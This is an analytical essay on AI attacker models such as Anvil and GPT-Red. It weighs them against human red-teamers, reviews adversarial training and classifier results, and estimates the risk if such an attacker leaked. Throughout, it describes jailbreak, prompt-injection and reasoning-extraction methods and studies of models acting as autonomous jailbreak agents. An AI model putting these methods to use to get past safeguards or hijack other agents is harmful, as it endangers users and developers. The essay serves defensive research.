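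Anvil found its first serious leak after 435 requests. Human experts needed about 102,200 requests, 235 times as many, and more than 27 hours.

These figures imply that the experts sent roughly one request per second, which nobody could do by typing, so they must have used software to generate or send most of their requests. The comparison is therefore between an attacker model and people with simpler automation, and we can probably learn little from it about what a person would achieve by hand. The ratio also overstates the difference in cost, because each of Anvil's requests comes from a powerful model that has processed the previous reply, whereas a script can send thousands of slight variations for very little money.

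Another reason the factor of 235 is imprecise is that it compares only the first success on each side, and the wait for a single random event varies a lot. If each side's requests succeeded independently at a constant rate, the 90% range for the true ratio between the two rates would be about 12 to about 4,500. Anvil would still be well ahead at the bottom of that range.

A better measure is how much each side had found after the same number of requests. By about 102,200 requests, when the experts got their first serious leak, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks. By the time the experts had made about 2.04 million requests, some 15 times Anvil's total of 132,000, their worst leaks were about as severe as Anvil's. Anthropic concluded that Anvil's main advantages were its efficiency and the number of different tasks it could reach.

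So human testers did find this weakness, but only after so many requests that a company monitoring its own service would have a good chance of noticing. An attacker who needs only 435 requests could pass for an ordinary busy customer. That is a reason for the developer to find the weakness first, and also to worry about who else might have a tool like Anvil.

### The strategies that only people used

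Anthropic sampled records of people's and Anvil's attacks in the biosecurity tests to learn whether their methods differed. Claude summarised the method behind each attack and sorted the summaries into 54 strategies. People used 48 of them and Anvil used 36.

| Who used the strategy | Kinds of strategy | How well they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher in 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
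| Anvil only | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

When Anvil and people used the same strategy, Anvil usually carried it out better, and the six kinds of strategy that only Anvil used were relatively strong. But Anvil did not use 18 of the 48 kinds that people had used, so a developer that replaced its bounty with Anvil would have lost those 18.

The 18 strategies that only humans found may also be more dangerous than their median score suggests. A strategy can score badly because the idea is poor or because the tester gave up early. Anvil did better than the humans on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, so it would probably score higher than they did on some of these 18 too. This would be easy to test, because researchers can already give Anvil starting strategies. Talented human testers may therefore be most useful for supplying unusual ideas that a machine can pursue through thousands of attempts.

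The same feature makes the table harder to interpret, because if researchers supplied some of the strategies that Anvil used, people thought of those first, and Anvil's share of the original ideas would be even smaller. Sampling could also have misled Anthropic in either direction, since a strategy missing from a sample may still appear in the full records. And the count depends on how finely Claude divided the attacks. Two strategies that Claude counted separately might exploit the same weakness, so one fix would stop both.

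The overlap gives a rough idea of what both sides missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here, Anvil used 30 of the people's 48 strategies, or 62.5%. If it had the same chance of using any strategy that exists, its 36 would be 62.5% of the total:

36 / 0.625 ≈ 58

That would leave about four kinds of strategy that neither the people nor Anvil used. The real number is probably larger, since both tend to try the obvious strategies and overlook the obscure ones. Anyone who tests with both should still expect to miss something.

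GPT-Red has different weaknesses. The Next Web reports that it is poor at attacks that develop over a long exchange and at prompt injections in images, and human testers still catch things it misses. Its training may explain the trouble with long exchanges, since many of its scenarios involved planting text in a file, a web page or an email, which gives an attacker little practice at leading a conversation. Not all attacker models have this weakness, as Anvil kept some exchanges going for thousands of messages. A developer could probably cover this gap with a second attacker model of a different design.

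Neither company treats its attacker model as a replacement for human testers. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red. Jessica Ji, an AI security analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also expects human expertise to remain very important.

### Unequal terms and interested judges

OpenAI and Anthropic each built the attacker, chose the targets and the human opponents, and scored the results. Both stood to gain if their attacker won, since OpenAI was announcing a new system and Anthropic was deciding whether it had met a public goal. The results could still be correct, and Anthropic published a count of the strategies that Anvil missed, which a company that only wanted praise would have left out. But small choices, such as which tasks to include or how to grade a borderline jailbreak, can favour one side.

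Access is one of the more important differences, since Anvil can check the classifiers' scores. Anthropic found that government red-teamers discovered more sophisticated weaknesses when they had deeper access to its systems. If the bounty participants had less information than Anvil, some of Anvil's lead came from that extra information.

There is some evidence that automation has an advantage even without inside access. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a fully automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers using only what an outsider could observe. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking those classifiers and had found one fully successful attack. UK AISI believes its own was the first automated attack to succeed. It was testing another organisation's safeguards, so it had no product to promote, although it did have its own attack to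 report. Its result also makes it less reassuring that people spent 1,700 hours on the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, without finding a universal jailbreak, since that may partly reflect the limits of human testers.

Money also affects the comparison. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Someone working for a prize has a good reason to stop once a submission qualifies, and to give up on a question that looks hopeless. An attacker model continues for as long as its operator pays. If the 2026 bounties offered similar incentives, Anthropic compared people trying to earn a prize with a system searching for the most severe jailbreak for every question.

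Paying human testers more would probably narrow the gap. A single $25,000 prize spread over all 430 hours of the bounty described above would come to about $58 an hour, and most participants would get nothing. Skilled security researchers can earn more than that elsewhere. A developer could raise the prize several times over and still spend little by the standards of AI companies, but a larger prize wouldn't help much if the developer had only two days to test before a launch.

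A fairer contest would give both sides the same access and the same budget in dollars, including the cost of computing power. Human testers could use ordinary software, since real attackers do. Graders from outside the company would score the jailbreaks without knowing who or what wrote them, and would publish how many each side had found by the end of each day, as well as the final total. The daily counts would show whether people catch up when they have more time or stop finding anything new.

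Anthropic may help make tests like this possible, because it has committed to embedding independent evaluators who would have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. They could examine the disputed cybersecurity attempts and regrade the bounty submissions without waiting for a new contest. Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support such evaluators and protect their independence.

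## Do the attacks they find make defences stronger?

The case for attacker models also assumes that developers can use the attacks they find to improve protection, including against attackers they have never tested. GPT-5.6 became much harder for GPT-Red to beat after OpenAI trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, and newer versions of Anthropic's classifiers held out longer against Anvil. There is less evidence about how well either defence works against attackers built by others.

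### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means training a target on attacks that beat it, so that it learns to resist them. Researchers first used it on small image-recognition systems. With a language model, the trainer might give the target an ordinary task, such as summarising reviews of a café, and plant a prompt injection in one review to try to make the target recommend a rival café. The trainer then uses reinforcement learning to reward summaries that cover the reviews properly and ignore the injection.

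The usual mathematical statement of the aim is to choose the target's weights, θ, so as to minimise

average over tasks x of [ max over attacks a in A of L(θ, x, a) ]

The loss L is large when attack a succeeds or the target fails at task x. The trainer looks for weights that minimise L under the worst attack in the set A. Ideally A would contain every possible attack, but in practice it contains only the ones the attacker can find, so the target gets no training against the rest.

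A better attacker should produce a better defence, because it gives the defender harder and more varied attacks to train on. OpenAI tested this in a controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender and three different attackers: a general model instructed to attack, a general model that could also try its attacks on the defender and revise them, and an attacker that kept learning through self-play. Defenders that trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks they hadn't trained on. Because the experiment varied the attacker, it is better evidence than a comparison of two commercial models, which differ in many other ways.

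The experiment used direct prompt injections, in which a user writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions. For example, the user might try to get a PIN that the developer has told the model never to reveal. Because the user is the attacker, this is closer to a jailbreak than to the café example, which is the kind OpenAI calls indirect.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's training, alongside the model's ordinary tasks. OpenAI's announcement gives three main results for direct injections:

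- On its hardest benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.
- GPT-Red succeeded in 0.05% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The class of attack that an early GPT-Red had discovered, which beat GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The sixfold improvement is hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't include the two failure rates. A fall from 60% to 10% and a fall from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold, but the first would leave a much more serious problem.

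The fall in the attacks' success rate from over 95% to under 10% is easier to assess. OpenAI's technical paper reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 already had substantial training against injections, but not against attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 is also newer and more capable, which may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of such a large change.

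According to The Next Web, more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against an older GPT-5, and fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6. A success rate near 23% is more than 400 times as high as 0.05%, but the two figures cover different sets of attacks. The 0.05% averages all GPT-Red's attempts at direct injection, weak ones included, in a set of test environments. The 23% covers only attacks that had already proved strong, and may include indirect injections.

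Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and five succeed, a rate of 0.05%. A tester then picks the 20 attempts that did best against older models, and four of the five successes are among them. The success rate for this selection is 20%, although neither the target nor the attacks have changed.

Other results in the technical paper are consistent with the press figure of 23%. OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they beat a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. It also excluded some datasets and all coding-agent tasks from this part of the training. In these tests, the attacks succeeded between 11% and just under 50% of the time. Some of those apparent successes are grading errors or ambiguous cases, which OpenAI says can keep any model from a perfect score.

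The average over all attempts is the better guide to how often GPT-Red would succeed if someone ran it against GPT-5.6. If a collection of proven attacks leaked, the figure for the strongest attacks would be more informative, because whoever obtained them would try the best ones first.

OpenAI saved the stronger attacks for the test instead of training GPT-5.6 on them. This gave the model less protection but made the measurement more accurate. That seems reasonable, especially since the company can train a later model on the attacks it held back.

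### Using Anvil to compare classifiers

Anthropic has also used Anvil to measure how hard classifiers are to beat. A list of old attacks can't establish which of two versions is harder to beat, because the newer one may simply have learned to block the attacks on the list. Anvil is a harder test because it revises its attacks in response to each version.

Anthropic applied this method to the classifiers that stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. It counted how many requests Anvil had to send before half of its test sessions produced a serious leak. This halfway point is a steadier measure than the first leak, and the researchers don't have to wait for sessions that may never succeed. Anthropic also replayed fixed attacks and measured how often extraction succeeded in real use of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. 智东西 reports the results:

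| Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests until half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests until half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | Not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

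The classifiers improved on every measure. The share of fixed attacks that got through fell by a factor of almost 80, but Anvil needed only three to three and a half times as many requests as before. As in the HackAgent study, the defences looked much stronger against fixed attacks than against attacks that adapted. Anvil could still get through, and 9,003 requests is a small number for a program to send.

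A threefold increase is still useful because it gives the company more chances to notice the attack. The cybersecurity tests show how much safeguards can slow an attacker even when they don't stop it. Anvil completed most tasks in 100 to 1,000 messages with safeguards off, but needed 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The safeguards also raised the cost of an attack by as much as 28 times.

The figures from real traffic are the most interesting, because those attackers didn't work for Anthropic. The percentages presumably refer to extraction attempts, since a third of all Fable 5.1's users can't have been stealing its reasoning. But Anthropic can count only the attempts it recognises, so it might miss a successful one that used an unfamiliar method. The zero for Fable 5.1 is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts, which 智东西 doesn't give. Zero successes in 100 attempts, for example,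 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

Anthropic cautions that it made several other improvements to its defences over the same period, so Anvil can't explain all of the fall in real extraction. By a rough calculation, if each request to Fable 5.1 became a third as likely to succeed, as Anvil's results suggest, the rate in real traffic should have dropped from 33.8% to about 11%, but it dropped to zero. The other changes may explain the difference, or real attackers may have relied on familiar attacks of the kind the new classifier almost always catches. Anthropic could learn more by running the old and new classifiers on the same recorded traffic and comparing what each would have blocked.

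### Has the target only learned to beat its own attacker?

Adversarial training carries a risk of overfitting, in which the target learns to recognise a particular attacker's usual methods without becoming much harder to attack in general. Similarly, a student who practises only on one teacher's old exams may do very well on that teacher's next exam but badly on anyone else's.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, tuning their attacks to each defence. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of them had found attack success rates near zero. Those tests had mostly used attacks that did not adapt to the defence. OpenAI cites this paper in explaining that it built GPT-Red because models trained on a limited collection of attacks quickly overfit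 to it and stay vulnerable to an attacker that adapts. Milad Nasr, the paper's first-named author, also worked on GPT-Red.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI gave it many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test, researchers took the attacks that an early version of the attacker had found against each of nine models and tried them on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each model instead of using one trick on all of them. A target trained on such varied attacks has less opportunity to learn a single habitual response.

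OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 in settings that differed from its training. It had GPT-Red rerun the prompt-injection contest against each of its recent models, letting it try attacks and revise them. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. This is encouraging, although at exactly 4% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 17 independent tries. The test also left out the other layers of safeguards, so the full product should resist attacks better than the model alone.

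All the attacks that people had written for the original contest failed against GPT-5.6, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. This resistance to old attacks is useful because criminals reuse what has worked before. But people wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6, so the result doesn't show how well the same people would do with new attacks.

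The order in which OpenAI trained the two models may matter more than any of these tests. GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during a test, but its weights never changed in response to GPT-5.6. Outside attackers, by contrast, can work on a single product for months after its release.

OpenAI's own experiments suggest that another round of training would help the attacker. During self-play, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to a new one. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a defender that didn't learn, it became a specialist, better against that defender but worse against unfamiliar models. A specialist would be enough for someone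 who only wanted to break GPT-5.6, so a determined attacker with a lot of computing power could probably do much better than 0.05%. Training a specialist would take a very large number of requests to the target, though, and OpenAI might notice them.

The attacker and the target are also closely related models. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and Anvil uses Claude to attack Claude. Models from the same company may share blind spots, so the attacker could miss the same attacks that the target is unprepared for. An attacker built on another company's model would better test whether the protection is general.

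A target can also inherit its attacker's weaknesses more directly. OpenAI trained GPT-Red less on long conversations, images and jailbreaks that seek forbidden information, so GPT-5.6 got less useful practice from it in those areas. GPT-5.6's impressive results on text injections don't show how well it resists attacks of those other kinds.

### Why injections may be easier to generalise about

Protection against prompt injections is more likely to work against new attackers than protection against jailbreaks is. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from a web page or email has no authority. Every indirect injection works only if the target treats such text as an instruction. If adversarial training teaches the target to keep track of where instructions come from, it should also help against injections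 that no attacker has thought of yet.

There is no comparably simple rule for jailbreaks. Users are entitled to give instructions, so the target has to judge the danger of each request from its content and how the answer could be used. Training on a thousand disguised requests may teach the target to recognise those disguises but still leave it vulnerable to a new one.

The history of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fits this expectation. The company tested the original classifiers in a public challenge in 2025, described in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Further human testing then found two kinds of attack that could evade them. Anthropic redesigned the system so that one classifier reads the target's answer together with the request that led to it. The new design can protect against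 more than those attacks, because it gives the classifier information it didn't have before.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, people attacked both designs and found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 requests to the old one and two in 226,000 to the new one. A weakness counted as high-risk if the attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The rate fell by about half, but with so few weaknesses, a split at least this favourable to the new design would come up about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally strong. The search times are more persuasive. People found four attacks that could get all eight questions answered by the old design, taking an average of 27 hours, and only one that could do so with the new design, which took 100 hours.

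Anthropic then built a cheaper version, and participants in its bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 requests. Expert testers outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic later built a stronger version, but the two groups' different results are a good reason to test a defence against several unrelated attackers before relying on it.

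Some results on other kinds of training are more hopeful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced the behaviour on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer conversations, and they worked on larger models. But these results are only weak evidence about attackers that adapt to the model's answers, because a benchmark's questions are fixed.

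Outside testing can also strengthen defences that don't depend on predicting the next attack. Anthropic says government testers in the United States and Britain helped improve its post-release monitoring and its ability to respond quickly. A company that can spot a new jailbreak within hours and block it doesn't have to anticipate every attack when it builds its classifiers.

### The cost in refused requests

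A defence can look stronger just because it refuses more requests, so anyone claiming an improvement should also measure how many legitimate requests the defence now refuses or mishandles.

A model trained to resist prompt injections may learn to ignore instructions it should follow. For example, a user may ask a coding agent to install a program by following its manual. Those instructions come from a file, as an injection would, but the user wants the agent to follow them. An agent that had learned to ignore every instruction in a file would fail at the job. OpenAI rewarded its defenders for finishing the user's task, which discourages this failure.

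OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests by default. It ran tasks designed to reveal excessive refusals, but the announcement gives no refusal rates. The technical paper also mentions such tests, but the results it discusses are all about robustness. The claim is plausible, since a company that sells agents has a strong commercial reason to keep them useful. But while readers can check how much protection OpenAI gained, they can't check whether the model became less useful as a result.

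Anthropic's original classifiers added 23% to the cost of computing. Their successor cut refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% of real traffic. That is about 3,300 fewer refusals per million requests, most of them for requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic achieved this partly by having a classifier that takes little computing check everything and pass anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The first classifier can be allowed many false alarms because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In an earlier version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier.

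The successor was also the most robust system in Anthropic's tests, so more protection doesn't always mean more refusals. But each classifier blocks exchanges above a set threshold of suspicion, and lowering that threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it widened the safety margin for Fable 5.

To compare two classifiers fairly, a developer has to set them to refuse equally often. Anthropic did this when it compared the old design with the new one, adjusting both to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. 智东西's account of the Anvil tests doesn't give refusal rates for the earlier and later classifiers. If the later versions were also stricter, some of the threefold increase in Anvil's requests came from that strictness, which also meant refusing more legitimate requests. Anthropic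 could have achieved that part of the increase by moving the threshold, without an attacker model.

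## What a stolen or copied attacker model would add

Stronger defences are the main benefit of building an attacker model. The most obvious risk is that somebody else ends up using it. The argument that this risk is too great has three premises:

1. An attacker model can get out of its developer's hands, or somebody can copy it.
2. It would help hostile people beyond what they can do with the tools they already have.
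3. They would do the harm before defences caught up.

A leak does serious harm only if all three conditions are true. If criminals already had attacker models as good as GPT-Red, for example, stealing it would embarrass OpenAI but change little else.

### Four routes out

Someone who stole GPT-Red's weights would get everything it had learned in training. They wouldn't need much expertise to direct it, because OpenAI found that GPT-Red responds well to general guidance about which strategies to try. Running it would be harder, because it started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and presumably needs the same expensive hardware. It would also get less feedback than in training, when it was often given the probability of each word the target chose. Companies don't normally make those probabilities public.

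A thief who could reach GPT-Red could probably reach OpenAI's other internal models. Someone who wanted forbidden information might prefer a model with reduced safeguards, which would answer directly, to one that tricks other models into answering. GPT-Red would be more useful for hijacking other people's agents, since a model with reduced safeguards doesn't give its owner access to a stranger's email.

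The published accounts give no sign that anyone has stolen either system. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red and 智东西's report on Anvil mention no theft, and an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), treats harm from GPT-Red as a possibility. But all three appeared within a day or so of the companies' announcements, so they can't rule out a later theft. A company might also not notice that someone had copied a file, or might choose not to disclose it.

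An insider could misuse an attacker model without stealing or copying it, by running it against another company's product and taking the attacks that worked, which would fit in an email. OpenAI has measures against this, including access controls, monitoring and an insider-risk programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*.

The best evidence about insiders comes from models with reduced safeguards rather than attacker models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that about 50,000 contractors had access to Claude models without the usual biological-weapons filters. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. The setting that turned off the filters also turned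 off the records reviewers would have needed. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

These facts make the insider route more believable, though they don't establish that anyone misused the models, and presumably far fewer people have access to GPT-Red or Anvil. A company can guard its weights well and still not know who is using an unsafe version of its model, or for what.

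Imitation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. It works best when the imitator can ask the original for thousands of examples, but outsiders can't query GPT-Red at all. OpenAI's technical paper prints some of its attacks, but too few to teach another model much. Anyone whose system GPT-Red attacks may also have copies of its attacks, as its messages to Vendy, the vending-machine agent, presumably stayed in the logs. Imitation is therefore a small risk while the attacker stays private, but the risk would grow if a developer sold access to it or if a large archive of its attacks leaked.

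Others could rebuild GPT-Red without a leak of any kind, so even perfect security around its weights would not stop them. OpenAI has published the main steps of the training, its approach to rewards and the kinds of scenario it used. OpenAI's announcement also showed competitors that the method works at large scale, which makes it a safer investment for them.

### How hard would GPT-Red be to rebuild?

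Chris Choquette-Choo, a lead author on the GPT-Red paper, told reporters that training a "super-attacker" from the published idea is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do", The Next Web reports. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring people, but the training details support the claim.

Computing power is one obstacle for an outsider trying to reproduce GPT-Red, given the size of its training run. GPT-Red also trained against a collection of OpenAI's own models, including the most robust ones. An outsider couldn't reproduce this by renting access to a closed model, because in self-play the defender's weights have to change too. OpenAI also made many of the scenarios by adapting the tasks it uses to train its products, and outsiders would have to build a similar range of realistic settings themselves.

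All of this makes it unlikely that a criminal group could build another GPT-Red, though a rival AI company or a wealthy government probably could. A rival company would have good reason to use its version to protect its own products, as OpenAI does, while a government might want one for spying.

But a criminal only needs an attacker that beats a particular target, not the best attacker available. The Microsoft and NVIDIA teams built useful attackers from fairly small models. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes work by Li and colleagues in which trained attackers with only 1 billion parameters jailbroke much larger models. A model of that size can run on an ordinary laptop. Choquette-Choo's claim is about matching GPT-Red, so it can be correct even if weaker copies are cheap and do a lot of damage.

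### What outsiders can already do

The harm from a leak depends on how much better the leaked attacker is than the tools people can already get. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four widely available models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each got one set of instructions and then held conversations of up to ten turns with nine target models, without further human help. The study used 70 harmful requests and scored the targets' answers for harm.

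Their best-known result is a success rate of 97.14%, but this doesn't mean that an attacker could expect to win 97% of its conversations. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. Someone who wants a forbidden answer and doesn't care which model it comes from would find that figure relevant. For anyone protecting a particular product, the results for each target matter more:

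| Target | Requests on which at least one attacker got the most harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |

The choice of attacker also made a big difference. DeepSeek-R1 got an answer with the top harm score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 did so on only 12.86%, partly because it kept revealing its plans to the target. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, only four of 900 replies got the top score. Much of the skill seems to come from general reasoning ability, so we should expect ordinary models to become better attackers as they improve, even if nobody trains them to attack.

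The models in the study came out in 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most of HackAgent's attacks.

OpenAI's tests compare GPT-Red more directly with an ordinary model, GPT-5.5. In the prompt-injection contest, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without testing it first. It did considerably better when it had tools for testing attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. In the ten scenarios with a coding agent, the two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

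A stolen GPT-Red would therefore add little against easy targets and more against difficult ones. The benefit to an outsider may be larger than this suggests, because OpenAI could run GPT-5.5 however it liked, while a member of the public who tried to use GPT-5.5 as an attacker might be refused and lose their account.

Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) is more sceptical that any particular model matters much. It argues that small, cheap open models can equal the leading ones if they have a better harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls its inputs and actions. The Czech company Aisle, for example, used a smaller model to reproduce results that Anthropic's Mythos had achieved in finding software vulnerabilities.

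If the same is true of attacks on AI systems, stolen weights add less than they seem to. But the example concerns ordinary software. In OpenAI's coding-agent test, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red used the same harness, so the difference in their results came from the weights. A better harness might have closed the gap, but OpenAI didn't test that.

GPT-Red discovered a class of prompt injections that was new to OpenAI's team, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper that Ye and colleagues found the same class separately. Keeping GPT-Red private therefore could not have kept that class of attack secret. This is only one case, and GPT-Red may have found other attacks that nobody outside OpenAI knows about.

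### Ordinary agents with a library of published research

Outsiders can also use AI agents to invent new attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave ordinary coding agents 33 published attack algorithms and asked them to devise better ones. These algorithms search automatically for text that will make a target produce a chosen output. The agents wrote a new version, tested it, studied the result and tried again, in runs of about 100 experiments.

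One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and use as a classifier. The researchers tested the algorithms on 40 dangerous queries that the agents hadn't seen. The best published algorithm got 19 past the classifier, and the best one devised by Claude Opus 4.6 got 32 past it. The agents also developed algorithms on three small models and a meaningless practice task. The researchers then tried these on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injections. The best one succeeded every time, while the best published algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after careful tuning.

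The agents relied heavily on the published work. Opus 4.6 did far worse when it started with only one of the algorithms, even though it could search the internet for others. Most of its improvements came from combining and adjusting existing ideas, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new type of algorithm. So in this field, much of what an attacker needs is already public, and an agent can put it together even if GPT-Red is withheld.

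No single company could prevent this by restricting its own models, either. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the practice task and slightly better against a smaller version of Meta's model. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi's weights and run it without asking permission.

The main limitation is that these algorithms need the target's weights, so they can't be run directly against Claude or GPT-5.6. For this reason, the researchers see limited potential for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. People who have a model's weights can often remove its refusals anyway, so the algorithms would be most useful against a company that runs a downloadable model as part of its own service. *Claudini* is weak evidence that outsiders could match GPT-Red or Anvil at attacking a closed commercial product.

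### The sessions that Claude's safeguards blocked

When Anthropic left Claude's safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions. Someone who stole or rewrote Anvil's program and connected it to an ordinary Claude account would therefore probably have trouble using it.

A patient attacker could keep opening new sessions until enough of them got past a block that stops 97%. Anvil used about 649 sessions in one campaign. To get that many through, an outsider would have to start about 21,600, leaving roughly 21,000 blocked sessions on Anthropic's records and giving the company plenty of opportunities to close the accounts. Some of the surviving sessions would probably also be blocked later.

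However, the figure is a maximum and covers only one company's safeguards. In the tests by Hagendorff and colleagues, all four models acted as attackers after a single set of instructions, although DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after succeeding. A thief could connect Anvil's program to a downloadable model that has no safeguards around it. The resulting attacker would probably be weaker, since Anvil's success rate usually rises with the strength of the Claude model running it. How much weaker is unknown, but the gap will shrink as downloadable models improve.

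The blocked sessions support Choquette-Choo's view that building a strong copy takes more than knowing the method, but for a different reason. Rebuilding GPT-Red takes a lot of computing power, whereas the obstacle to rebuilding Anvil is getting a capable model that will carry out attacks. Safeguards can prevent access to such a model only while the best freely available models remain clearly worse.

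### How long the advantage would last

A stolen attacker is most useful before developers have fixed the weaknesses it can find. OpenAI achieved its sixfold improvement against direct injections within about four months, so a developer that has the attacker might need a few months to make its products much more resistant. If a classifier can block a weakness, the developer might need only hours or days.

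Some attacks also have simple remedies. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed safety reminder to every message sent to a target. Only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages then got the most harmful kind of answer, and the average harm score fell by more than half. The researchers caution that the reminder might make the targets less helpful, and an attacker that knew about it might adapt.

Developers who don't have the attacker would take longer to fix their models, because they might not know about the theft and couldn't generate the attacker's attacks to train on. Even after a developer fixes its model, some customers keep using older versions, and nobody can recall a downloadable model from people who already have it. When OpenAI replayed GPT-Red's attacks against several of its models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against the earlier ones.

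The advantage can also end when others get comparable tools. If such tools would have become freely available after six months anyway, a theft today brings the harm forward by six months. The period of exposure therefore ends when defences improve or equivalent tools appear, whichever comes first.

### An illustrative estimate

Suppose that a developer wants to estimate how many additional successful attacks would result from a leak of its attacker model. Let q be the chance of a leak and n the number of systems that hostile users would attack each month. Let d be the added success, meaning the share of those systems that the leaked attacker would beat minus the share that available tools would beat. If the exposure lasts T months, then

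expected added successes = q × n × d × T

With invented inputs of a 5% chance of a leak, 100 systems attacked each month, a 20-percentage-point increase in attack success and six months of exposure, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.05 × 100 × 0.20 × 6 = 6. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
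| Chance of a leak | 1% | 1.2 | 20% | 24 |
| Added success | 2 points | 0.6 | 70 points | 21 |
| Period of exposure | 1 month | 1 | 24 months | 24 |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the answer, and the input we are least sure of matters most. All three have wide ranges, though the range for added success at least has some connection to measurements. GPT-Red's lead over human testers against GPT-5.1 was 71 points, which is close to the high value. Its success rate in direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.05% per attempt, or about 2% over 40 independent attempts, so a thief could gain at most about two points against that model.

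Added success depends on the target much more than the other inputs do. The probability of a leak is the same whatever the target, but the leaked model could add almost nothing against one product and a great deal against another. Averaging across products would hide which ones are in danger.

The developer can do more about the chance of a leak than about any other input, but there is hardly any evidence for how large that chance is. Better security might cut it from 5% to 1%, which would reduce the estimate by four fifths. Better security would not change the chance that somebody rebuilds the attacker from the published method.

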